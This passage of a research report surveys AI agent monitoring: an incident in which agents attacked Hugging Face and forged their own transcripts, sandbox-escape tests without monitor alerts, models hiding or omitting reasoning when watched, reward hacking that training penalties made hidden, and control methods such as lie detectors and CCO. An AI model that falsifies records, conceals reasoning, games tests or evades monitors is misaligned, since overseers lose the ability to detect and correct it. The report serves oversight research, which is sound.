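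The analysis was hard to check because a single message made little sense without a lot of context. For example, the investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name, usually that of one of the main organisers. Monitors may also miss more when records are long. Kezendirane cites a 2026 study by Martin and Roger in which frontier monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

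To check whether they had been given most of the relevant transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the run that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. This result is more trustworthy than the anecdotes about motives, because tracing a message to its author requires far less judgement than deciding why the agent wrote it.

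Despite these problems, the team thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. That is a fair reason to use AI analysts to reconstruct a known incident, but a weaker reason to rely on them to decide whether an incident has occurred, because nobody rereads the runs they judge harmless.

### What an outside assessor should test

When a developer says it monitors its agents, it is making separate claims about coverage, capability and trust, and an assessor has to test each one differently.

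Coverage is the share of agents' activity that reaches a monitor. The figure depends heavily on which activity the developer counts. In March, OpenAI put its coverage at 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but such a figure can leave out agents that are being trained or tested, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. An assessor can check a coverage figure by picking runs at random from an independent record of computing use and asking for the monitor's verdict on each.

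*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports a number of weaknesses in OpenAI's system as it stood on 21 July 2026. The three-week exercise that summer concentrated on how much agent activity the company monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. Rein, of METR, and Kaufman, of Redwood Research, had access to OpenAI's code, the monitors' prompts and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen of its staff. An assessor could not have answered either question from published detection rates alone, because those rates cover only the runs that reach a working monitor.

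Capability is how well the monitor separates bad runs from good ones. The assessor should ask for both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate on runs that the developer did not use to design the monitor. The assessor should also find out whether the good runs include honest failures. A kind of misbehaviour that the monitor's instructions don't mention is worth adding too, since Kezendirane's better monitor scored zero on that. The assessor can also test the human response by planting such cases in ordinary traffic without telling the people who handle the alerts.

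To trust a monitor, a developer needs to know that it reports what it finds and that the record it reads is genuine. GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the Hugging Face incident, but about 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have detected any. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models judge others from the same company more leniently. A developer could use a smaller or older model that it has less reason to suspect, but the small monitors performed worst in Kezendirane's test. Having models from different developers check the same record, and people investigate any disagreements, would reduce the risk with a smaller loss of skill.

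The records also need protection. In at least 96 (about 7%) of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases found were small, obvious tests, but more careful forgeries would have been harder to find. Rein argues that developers should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted and give the systems that record them the same protection as other critical security systems. Monitors also depend on agents reasoning in text that reveals what they are doing. Agents could stop doing this if developers train models on the monitors' alerts.

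## Will the evidence that monitors read last, and can models be trained on it?

Even a skilled monitor is of little use if the record it reads no longer shows what the agent is doing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability therefore depends on the watched model as well as the monitor, so a new model can be harder to monitor than the last one even if monitors have improved.

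### What actions, reasoning and activations reveal

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes four places to look for evidence: actions, chains of thought (the text a model writes while reasoning), internal activations, and messages between agents, such as those on the message board in the Hugging Face incident.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
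| Actions | Conduct that is incriminating in itself, such as copying a customer database to an outside address | Harmful work can look the same as routine or merely poor work |
| Chain of thought | Plans and motives, often before the agent acts | The model may leave things out, or not need to write them down |
| Activations | Information that the model never puts into words | Someone has to decode them, and a probe trained on one kind of failure may miss another |

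Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, describes monitoring only actions as a minimum that works where harmful actions are obvious but is not enough. Probes are already used for some production tasks, while more advanced ways of reading activations remain experimental.

METR's experiment with hidden second tasks also measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps monitors. According to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), monitors caught GPT-5 over 50 percentage points more often when they could read its reasoning. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, or because monitors already caught Claude very often from its actions alone.

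Monitors would lose the large gain from reading a model's reasoning if that reasoning stopped being informative. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

*How does information access affect LLM monitors* found that monitors with less information often did better than monitors that read all the reasoning and every tool call. One remedy is to have the monitor first extract the relevant passages and then judge only those. With a small monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, this raised the detection of sabotaged code by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best approach. In other settings, the method did better than the alternatives or about as well.

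### Why models write their plans down

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones. A single pass therefore allows only a limited number of steps in sequence. To reason for longer, the model has to write an intermediate result and read it back in. If a model can do 50 steps in sequence in one pass and a plan takes 500, it needs at least ten passes and has to write down an intermediate result at least nine times.

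Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this makes the written reasoning a promising place to look for an intention to misbehave, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one. Models also tend to reason aloud when they don't need to, but training could change that tendency more easily than it could remove a need to reason aloud.

A model needs to write out its reasoning when that reasoning is long, but misconduct may not take much reasoning. An agent may need thousands of words to repair a program but only one short step to decide to delete the failing test. The text can also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the answer. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak accepts this but argues that the reasoning may be faithful enough in many of the cases that matter. A monitor doesn't need a complete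 account of the model's thinking, since one sentence about fooling the grader is enough to justify an investigation.

Some flaws would not show up in a model's reasoning, even if that reasoning were honest. Taylor notes that misbehaviour is usually much harder to catch when the model isn't aware of it, as with an isolated backdoor. A sleeper agent, for example, may have no plan for its reasoning to reveal.

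### OpenAI's measurements

Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, set out to measure how much a monitor can learn from OpenAI's and other companies' models. They used three kinds of tests:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
- **Process.** The monitor has to tell how the model reached its answer, for example whether it used a forbidden shortcut.
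- **Outcome property.** The monitor has to tell whether the finished work has a certain property, such as a deliberate flaw.

OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, reports that monitors did far worse when they saw only actions and final outputs than when they could read the reasoning. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Guan's team also found that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time had not materially reduced monitorability, which was reassuring because many people had expected it to.

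The results suggested that developers could make monitoring easier by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability, but it uses more computing power overall. A weak monitor did better against a strong agent when the monitor had more time to think, and the extra time helped more if the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. Guan and colleagues also improved detection by asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the agent's reasoning behind its replies.

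### The "Loss of Oversight" report

In May 2026, AISI asked whether the conditions that make monitoring work would last. It interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits, reviewed the literature, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. AISI concluded that existing methods largely work well on today's systems but rely on properties these systems happen to have and could lose.

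The most severe change would be a move to latent reasoning, in which a model does its extended thinking in internal states instead of text. Its limited number of layers would then no longer force it to write anything a person can read. Agents might also store memories as lists of numbers, which investigators would have to decode, whereas they can now read an agent's notes directly. If agents kept changing their own weights between sessions, tests done before release might no longer apply to the model in use.

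The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will take over, and about whether a developer can prevent enough harm by monitoring a model's actions and blocking or undoing suspicious ones. People who think this is enough can accept some loss of readable reasoning, but skeptics will want stronger evidence that the model is aligned before using it at all.

Reading a model's activations is the most obvious fallback, but according to the report, current methods are not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Another fallback is to train models to be forthcoming, for instance by confessing to misconduct. Many of the experts thought this could become a central part of oversight with enough effort. But a model might learn to confess in training and not in real use, and nobody has settled how likely that is.

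These are judgements about what could happen, not measurements. The experts' agreement that oversight is at risk doesn't show how soon it will fail. Taylor, the lead author, personally thinks oversight is currently fairly decent but not great. The report's ratings of likelihood and severity cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research.

### What AISI measured in December

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked several of these properties in AISI's tests of models before release. They concluded on 2 December that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

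| Property | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics problems solved without written working | About 6 minutes' work for a strong competition student | About 40 minutes' work (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Leaving specified content out of the reasoning when told to | Less successful | More successful, but hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words |
| Escaping the weakest simulated sandbox without an alert from a monitor that reads only actions | Under 15% of attempts | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) and 32% (a model code-named Derwent) |

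The mathematics result bears directly on the argument that models have to write down long reasoning. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated almost seven times as long as the previous best. These ratings, in minutes, measure the difficulty of the problems, not how long the model thinks, and skill at competition mathematics may not carry over to planning an attack. But an agent can spread misconduct over many small steps, and as it becomes able to reason further without writing, more of those steps will be small enough to work out that way.

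The second result is about models' control over the text. AISI told the models what to omit, so the test shows that they can hide something on request, but not how often they do so in real use. The failures over very long reasoning are somewhat reassuring, since a model doing a demanding task would have to keep up the concealment for a long time.

In the third test, AISI instructed models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. The 45% excludes the 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs in which it refused. With those included, about 16% of its runs ended in an undetected escape. The model was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the figure comes from the weakest sandbox. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions. Derwent, the newest model tested, escaped less often than Mythos 5.2, so the rate doesn't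 rise steadily with each new model.

Models also change what they write when they think somebody is reading. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com), OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once the company told them a monitor was watching. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* similarly found that monitors that read reasoning work significantly better on agents that don't know about them. A developer that trains models on public descriptions of its monitoring may therefore lose some of the evidence its monitors read.

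The companies' own reports also show declines in monitorability. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical review of GPT-6 Astra's safety documentation, quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability decreased on its standard tests. OpenAI's finding is stronger evidence than AISI's mathematics test because OpenAI measured how well monitors performed, while AISI measured only an ability that might help a model avoid them.

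### Why reasoning is becoming less informative

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied what affects two abilities similar to those AISI measured: solving problems without a chain of thought and controlling what the chain of thought contains. Models that were better at predicting ordinary text before any further training were also better at solving problems without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their chain of thought.

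These changes can happen without any attempt to hide anything. Developers make models better at predicting text because this makes them more capable in general, and unwritten reasoning improves as a side effect. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up, though it calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

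Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of that study, had already warned of this in September. OpenAI's bet had been to reward a model for its results without supervising its reasoning, so that it would have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. In Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, the essay that set out the problem, the company's ability to rely on this is described as diminishing. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) summarises the three reasons:

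- Reasoning now blends with conversation, which OpenAI has to supervise anyway.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models are becoming more capable without writing their reasoning down.

Blending reasoning with conversation is a problem even if the developer never grades the chain of thought. An agent that works with people and other agents writes messages throughout a task, and the developer has good reason to train it to make them polite and discreet. If the model writes its private reasoning the same way it writes messages, that politeness and discretion can carry over to its reasoning.

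These findings and Guan's result that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability could both have been right at the time, although they seem to conflict. A model can become better at controlling its reasoning without using that ability, and Guan's result also came from earlier models with less training. The decline in OpenAI's own tests of Astra suggests that the reassuring result held for less than a year.

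However, 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, their reasoning remained transparent. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully manipulated that reasoning. AISI thinks monitoring remains useful where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, although it sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

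### Preserving what monitors can read

Some proposed remedies only require developers to assess changes before making them. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider how each decision about training or architecture will affect monitorability. A company could run the same monitorability tests on every new version and weigh any large drop against gains in speed or ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for standards for measuring monitorability. AISI points out that without regular measurement, some of the loss could go unnoticed.

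Other remedies cost money. Using a smaller model that reasons for longer makes sense for sensitive work, but a company competing on price will not want to do it everywhere. Follow-up questions cost less because a monitor can ask them only about suspicious runs. But they rely on the agent giving informative answers, so they are likely to be least useful against an agent that can control what it writes.

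A developer can also prepare for the loss of readable reasoning by building up other evidence. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that OpenAI had no promising backup plan and did not use other methods of looking inside the model. OpenAI's October account of its layered system does include activation probes. It is much less certain that probes can replace readable reasoning, since they detect only what someone has trained them to detect.

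### When a monitor's verdict becomes a reward

Supplying a safe training signal is a harder standard for a monitor to meet than detecting misconduct. This matters because developers may be tempted to use good monitors while they last, by penalising a model in training whenever a monitor catches it. Taylor notes that the oversight in the May report is weaker than scalable oversight in the strict sense, which asks whether the techniques could be robust enough to train superhuman systems.

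Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, tested the idea at OpenAI. They showed that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could catch reward hacking in programming tasks by reading the chain of thought of a stronger reasoning model such as o3-mini. This could work far better than reading actions and outputs alone. They then penalised the reasoning model in training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The penalty reduced such reasoning more than it reduced the cheating, because the model learned to cheat without stating its intention.

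The formula for ideal RLHF training shows how this can happen. It multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(β × score), where β is the strength of the training. Suppose a run scores 1 if it passes the tests, honestly or not, and 0 if it fails, but the monitor's penalty cancels the reward for any run that states an intention to cheat. The table uses β = 3.

| Kind of run | Before training | Trained without the penalty | Trained with the penalty |
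|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | 70% | 10% | 24% |
| Honest success | 8% | 24% | 55% |
| Cheating, intention stated | 20% | 60% | 7% |
| Cheating, intention unstated | 2% | 6% | 14% |

With the penalty, the model cheats in 21% of runs instead of 66%. But unstated cheating is more than twice as common, and the share of cheating that the monitor can detect falls from ten cases in eleven to one in three. With β at 6, the model still cheats in about 20% of runs but states its intention in only one case in 40, so a developer who watched only the alerts would think the problem was almost solved.

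OpenAI has a rule against using alerts in the reward for individual samples, which are single attempts at a training task. If the company lowered the reward for each attempt that raised an alert, attempts that did the same thing without raising one would gain by comparison. The company can still read an alert, investigate the cause and change something that affects all the attempts. The rule removes the most direct pressure on the reasoning, but other pressures remain, as Pachocki's point about conversation shows.

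A drawback of the rule is that it also discourages process supervision, which rewards good reasoning step by step. Commenters on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recalled that AI safety researchers had once favoured supervising the process over rewarding results alone. Some people at OpenAI later preferred to reward results, specifically to keep training pressure off the chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open the possibility that process supervision is the better choice, even if it makes reasoning less useful to monitors.

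### Training with a lie detector

Experiments with lie detectors show that training on an overseer's verdicts doesn't always produce evasion. Cundy and Gleave introduced the method in 2025, under the name SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). It addresses the problem that a rater may prefer a plausible lie to an honest answer, and works as follows:

1. Fit a probe to the model's activations, using examples labelled truthful or deceptive.
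2. Run the probe on each answer that needs a preference label, and flag those with high scores.
3. Send flagged answers to an expensive, trusted labeller, and the rest to a cheap one who makes more mistakes.
4. Fit a reward model to the resulting preferences and train the language model on it, as in ordinary RLHF.

The last step doesn't use the detector, so the language model never receives the detector's score directly. It can still learn to evade the detector, because lies that the detector misses go to the cheap labeller. If the labeller prefers them, the reward model learns to reward that kind of lie.

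Cundy and Gleave found that whether the model became honest or deceptive depended on how accurate the detector was, how strongly training penalised drift from the starting model, and how much the model explored new answers. With reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, deception could exceed 85%. The same training produced honest models if the detector caught a large enough share of lies or the drift penalty was strong enough. With DPO, which learned from a fixed set of answers, deception stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. A model that tries new answers has more chances to find a lie that the detector misses.

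Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the method on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest Llama to 14% in the largest. Larger models' activations separate honest from deceptive answers more cleanly, and this outweighed the risk that their reward models learn more precisely what a cheap labeller misses.

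That trend is encouraging, but the level of honesty is still poor. The detector missed only 1% of the lies it was set to catch, but after training, undetected lies were many times more common than that. The trends were also noisier with less sensitive detectors, especially in the Qwen models.

SOLiD-Defer, a cheaper version, rejects every flagged answer instead of sending it to a trusted labeller. It did almost as well because the detector rarely flagged an honest answer. Its performance depends on that low false-alarm rate, which rose sharply when the detector was trained on different data. The table shows how many honest answers detectors flagged when set to catch 90% of the lies.

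| Detector's training data | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of conversations as the task | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Two other collections of truths and lies | 3.7% and 14% | 43% and 67% |

Out of 100,000 honest answers, the best Llama detector would mistakenly send 300 to the trusted labeller, while the worst Qwen detector would send 67,000. The transferred detectors kept undetected deception about as low as the original one did, so their failure was the extra work they created for the labeller. A similar problem arose when the detector had learned from text by other models and the language model then trained on its own answers. At high detection rates, the detector for the 8-billion-parameter Llama flagged more than half of all truthful answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to spend first on varied, representative training data for the detector, and to match it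 to the data used to train the model.

Anyone could also identify the lies in these experiments from the conversation, so a monitor that read the text would have beaten the probe. The study did not include reasoning models or training on tasks that a program can check, which is a growing share of training. It shows that developers can use a detector in preference training without always making it unreliable, but it doesn't test the case where they would most need one, when nobody can see the lie in the text.

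### Should an overseer be kept for audits?

The dispute over Steinhardt's essay was partly about whether using an overseer only for audits wastes it. An audit that finds no problems is most informative if training has not taught the model to pass it, but the failures an overseer finds are also the kind of data that could correct the model.

The separation is never complete, because developers act on audits. A company that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alerts has also selected for avoiding alerts. But choosing one version out of ten can pass on at most about 3.3 bits of information about what the overseer notices, whereas a million yes-or-no verdicts used as rewards could pass on up to a million bits. An occasional decision based on an audit is therefore much less likely to teach a model to evade its overseer than a penalty on every sample.

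Correcting the training environment or data is a middle course. Suppose a monitor finds that an agent passed a programming task by editing the tests. The developer can make the test files read-only and train again. The agent then gets no reward for trying to edit the tests, whether or not it mentions this in its reasoning. A penalty based on the monitor's alerts would instead have given the agent an incentive to leave the edits out of its reasoning. Removing bad training examples also avoids creating that incentive.

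This works best for reward hacking, because the cause is often a faulty task that someone can repair. It is harder to apply to a general tendency to deceive, because nobody may know which data or tasks produced it. Developers can also repair only the faults that the overseer exposes. If an agent can cheat in an obvious way and a subtle way, and the developer blocks only the obvious one, the subtle one still earns the reward and may become more common.

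A developer who trains directly on an overseer's verdicts can keep a second overseer, built from different data, out of training as a check. If the first overseer's alerts fall by 90% and the second's by only 20%, the model has probably learned to evade the first overseer more than it has learned to behave well. The comparison fails if both overseers miss the same misbehavior, so it would help if one read the chain of thought and the other read activations.

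## What should happen when a system appears close to failure?

An alert is useful only if there is a better option than letting the agent continue. An operator or a program could stop the run, undo the last step, start again, hand the job to a stronger model or ask a person. Even an accurate risk score isn't enough to choose among these options, because it estimates only what will happen if the agent continues.

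*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two unfinished runs that a monitor scores at the same 82% risk of failure. A stronger model could still rescue run A, but nothing can rescue run B. The best response is to hand run A to the stronger model and abandon run B, but any rule based only on the risk score must treat both runs the same way.

The missing information is the value of each intervention, meaning its average result from this point on, minus any penalty for intervening. Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handover subtracts 0.05. If the stronger model would succeed 90% of the time from run A, handing over A is worth 0.75. If it would always fail from run B, handing over B is worth −1.05, so quitting is better.

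Ordinary records don't contain these values, because they show only the outcome of the action somebody took. Zhang and colleagues therefore replayed runs up to the same point and tried every option from there. Their main test used ALFWorld, a set of simulated, text-based household tasks, with agents of 7 and 8 billion parameters and an idealised expert that could take over. They measured regret, the average value a decision rule loses compared with the best option at each point. The monitors in the table had the same inputs but learned to predict different things.

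| What the monitor predicts | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail if it continues | 0.513 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 |
| Whether a handover would succeed | 0.124 |
| The value of a handover | 0.094 |
| The values of continuing and of a handover | 0.069 |

Better calibration of the risk score would not have closed this gap. Among points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the two groups were mixed all along the scale. Recalibration changes the scores but keeps the points in the same order, so it could not separate them. Recalibrating a confidence score reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but its regret stayed at 0.318.

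The advantage held in a more realistic test on 300 new tasks, in which GPT-5.4 took over instead of the idealised expert. A rule that acted on the risk of failure handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. When every task was handed over, 40% succeeded.

The practical gain is smaller than these figures suggest. A failure lowered the score as much as a success raised it, so the better controller's average score was only 0.03 higher than quitting every task at the start would have given. The test also can't show how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from knowing when to quit. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was having the model check its own answer, regret fell by 0.03 or less, since no controller can gain much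 from an intervention that rarely works. Collecting the training data also requires an environment that researchers can replay, which rules out tasks such as sending real refunds.

### When intervening makes things worse

Interrupting a run that was going well can ruin it. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off with three rates: the share of runs that fail without intervention (p), the share of those failures that intervention rescues (r), and the share of runs that would have succeeded but that intervention spoils (d).

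change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

One study trained a small model to predict failure, then either undid the agent's last action or added a warning whenever the predicted risk was high. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94 overall and 0.90 on runs by MiniMax-M2.1. Yet on questions that require combining several facts, MiniMax's success rate fell from 64% to below 39% with every version of the intervention. The success rate of another model, GLM-4.7, fell by at most four points.

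Intervention helped a little on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. In a trial with Qwen-3-8B, about 89% of runs failed without intervention. Intervening rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed and spoiled 56% of those that would have succeeded. At these rates, the formula gives a gain of 4.5 percentage points, and intervention helps only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail. The best-supported gain in the full test was 2.8 points.

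Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three rates in a trial of 50 tasks before switching on any automatic intervention. The trial should reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but its estimates are rough when success is rare. One pass through 50 ALFWorld tasks would produce only about five successes, too few to estimate precisely how often the intervention spoils them.

The right intervention also depends on why the run is failing. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, point out that a system should stop or ask a person if the task is too hard for any available model, switch to a stronger model if the current one is too weak, and retry only if the attempt was unlucky. They examined 3,492 programming runs by seven models and found that adding monitors that read the runs did not measurably improve predictions based on the task's difficulty and the model's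 general ability.

A monitor that detects only task difficulty directs retries to the wrong runs. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and the two are equally common. Nine in ten failures are on hard tasks, where a retry works only 10% of the time. The monitor will flag those and miss the failures on easy tasks, which a retry would usually fix. FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that restarts unpromising programming runs, cut token use by 14.6 to 20.4%, according to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, but Shi and Assunção note that restarting raised the success rate by only 0.2 points. Retrying the wrong runs may explain why the gain was so small.

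Switching between models of similar strength is less promising than their combined success rate suggests. The best of the seven models solved 76.8% of the tasks, and at least one model solved 86.8%. Shi and Assunção found that chance alone would produce a gap that large even if the models ranked in the same order on every task. In a separate trial with two older Llama models, choosing a model for each task based on the models' past runs on that task gained 0.09 points. Zhang's handovers probably worked better because GPT-5.4 is far stronger than the agents it replaced.

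### Calibrated Collective Oversight

A controller can also learn from harm as it happens, by making the agent more cautious after a failure and less cautious after safe work. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, call their version Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO). It repeats five steps:

1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score, U. One option is always a cautious baseline, a0, such as doing nothing or asking a person.
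2. Several overseers, usually weaker models, score every action.
3. The controller adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the baseline. In situation s, with q_i as the score from overseer i, the penalty is Δ(s,a) = Σ|q_i(s,a) − q_i(s,a0)|.
4. The controller picks the action with the highest U − λΔ, where λ is the weight on the overseers' concern. The baseline wins ties.
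5. The controller observes a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1, then updates the weight: λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α). Here α is the target loss rate and η sets the size of the adjustment.

The table shows how the choice changes with λ when an agent offers three versions of a software patch.

| Patch | U | Δ | U − λΔ at λ = 0 | at λ = 0.5 | at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.8 | **0.90** | 0.50 | −3.10 |
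| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | **0.55** | 0.10 |
| Baseline | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.20** |

With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, one failure raises λ by 0.095 and each safe step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe steps cancel one failure, which matches the target of one failure in 20 steps (5%). If failures come more often, λ climbs until the controller starts choosing safer actions.

The penalty comes from attainable utility preservation, which *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed for agents whose goal may be slightly wrong. A factory robot that breaks a machine becomes less able to achieve many goals, probably including the one its designers should have given it. The method therefore penalises each action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. This worked in small grid worlds even when the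 other goals were random, and in one of them five such goals were enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method to larger worlds with a single random goal.

Turner's penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost anything. That reason applies poorly to CCO, which penalizes a patch even if every overseer rates it as safer than the baseline. Turner's method also underestimated delayed effects, and its simplest version failed a test in which the agent should have left its off switch alone. CCO has a similar weakness if its overseers consider only the next action.

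Turner and colleagues had to choose λ by hand. The rule for adjusting it comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), which proved that such a rule controls the average loss if the system is "eventually safe". A system is eventually safe if enough caution, kept up for a fixed number of steps, always brings the loss down to an acceptable level. CCO meets this condition by assuming that the baseline does no harm and that a large enough λ always leads to the baseline.

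### What it costs to be cautious

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on 300 real software issues. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, one each at low, moderate and high effort. The low-effort patch was the baseline. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told Sonnet to hide a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each patch, and each copy saw only four random files from the project.

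| Rule | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| CCO, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

CCO kept close to its targets, but at the 5% target it solved half as many issues as the agent did without oversight. A simple rule could have come close to that result without any overseers. Accepting the high-effort patch on a random 9% of issues and the baseline on the rest would also choose flawed patches 5% of the time, and would solve about 13.5% of the issues. CCO solved roughly two more in 300. Always choosing the moderate patch would also have avoided every planted flaw, since that patch never contained one, and would probably have been harder for CCO to beat.

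The controller's main contribution was to set the right level of caution without advance information about how often the agent would cheat. When the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through, CCO with a 5% target let through 6.1% during the 80% period, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold let through 18.2%. In a repeat with GPT-5.4 models, even a single overseer kept the rate at 7.1%, compared with 4.7% for ten.

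The other test used text adventure games that reward players for reaching goals, sometimes by lying or stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of Haiku each watched for one kind of wrongdoing.

| Rule | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35 | 0% | 250 |
| CCO, 5% target | 6.2% | 40 | 6.1% | 316 |
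| CCO, 10% target | 10.9% | 49 | 8.2% | 332 |
| CCO, 15% target | 12.7% | 56 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54 | 30.0% | 435 |

At the 15% target, caution did not reduce the reward in one game and reduced it by about a fifth in the other. However, another call to Sonnet counted the violations in each possible action, and the action with the fewest was the baseline. The system therefore had a good estimate of the safest action before it acted, which it would often lack in real use.

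### What the guarantee leaves out

Overman and Bayati prove that, over the first T steps,

average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1)/T

where λ_safe is a weight high enough that the controller always chooses the baseline. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. With λ_safe at 1, λ starting at 0, η = 0.1 and a 5% target, the average loss can be as high as 16% over 100 steps and 6.1% over 1,000.

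A developer usually won't know λ_safe, which depends on how well the overseers distinguish harmful actions from the baseline. If they all give a sabotaged patch the same scores as the baseline, its penalty is zero and no value of λ will block it. The theorem excludes this case. In practice, each resulting failure would raise λ, which would suppress actions the overseers did find unusual but leave the sabotage unpenalized.

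The guarantee also depends on someone observing the losses. The researchers knew which patches contained flaws because they had planted them. In ordinary use, a flaw may go unnoticed for months while the controller counts the step as safe and lowers λ. Overman and Bayati show that limited delays, and errors that average out, do little damage, but missed harm doesn't average out. If reviewers discover only one flaw in five, an observed rate of 5% means a true rate of 25%.

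Doing nothing isn't always harmless, either. Stopping a household robot can leave a stove on, and halting a database transfer halfway may be worse than finishing it. Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing the baseline and stayed within 1.1 percentage points of a 10% target with each, but at least two safe patches were always available in that test.

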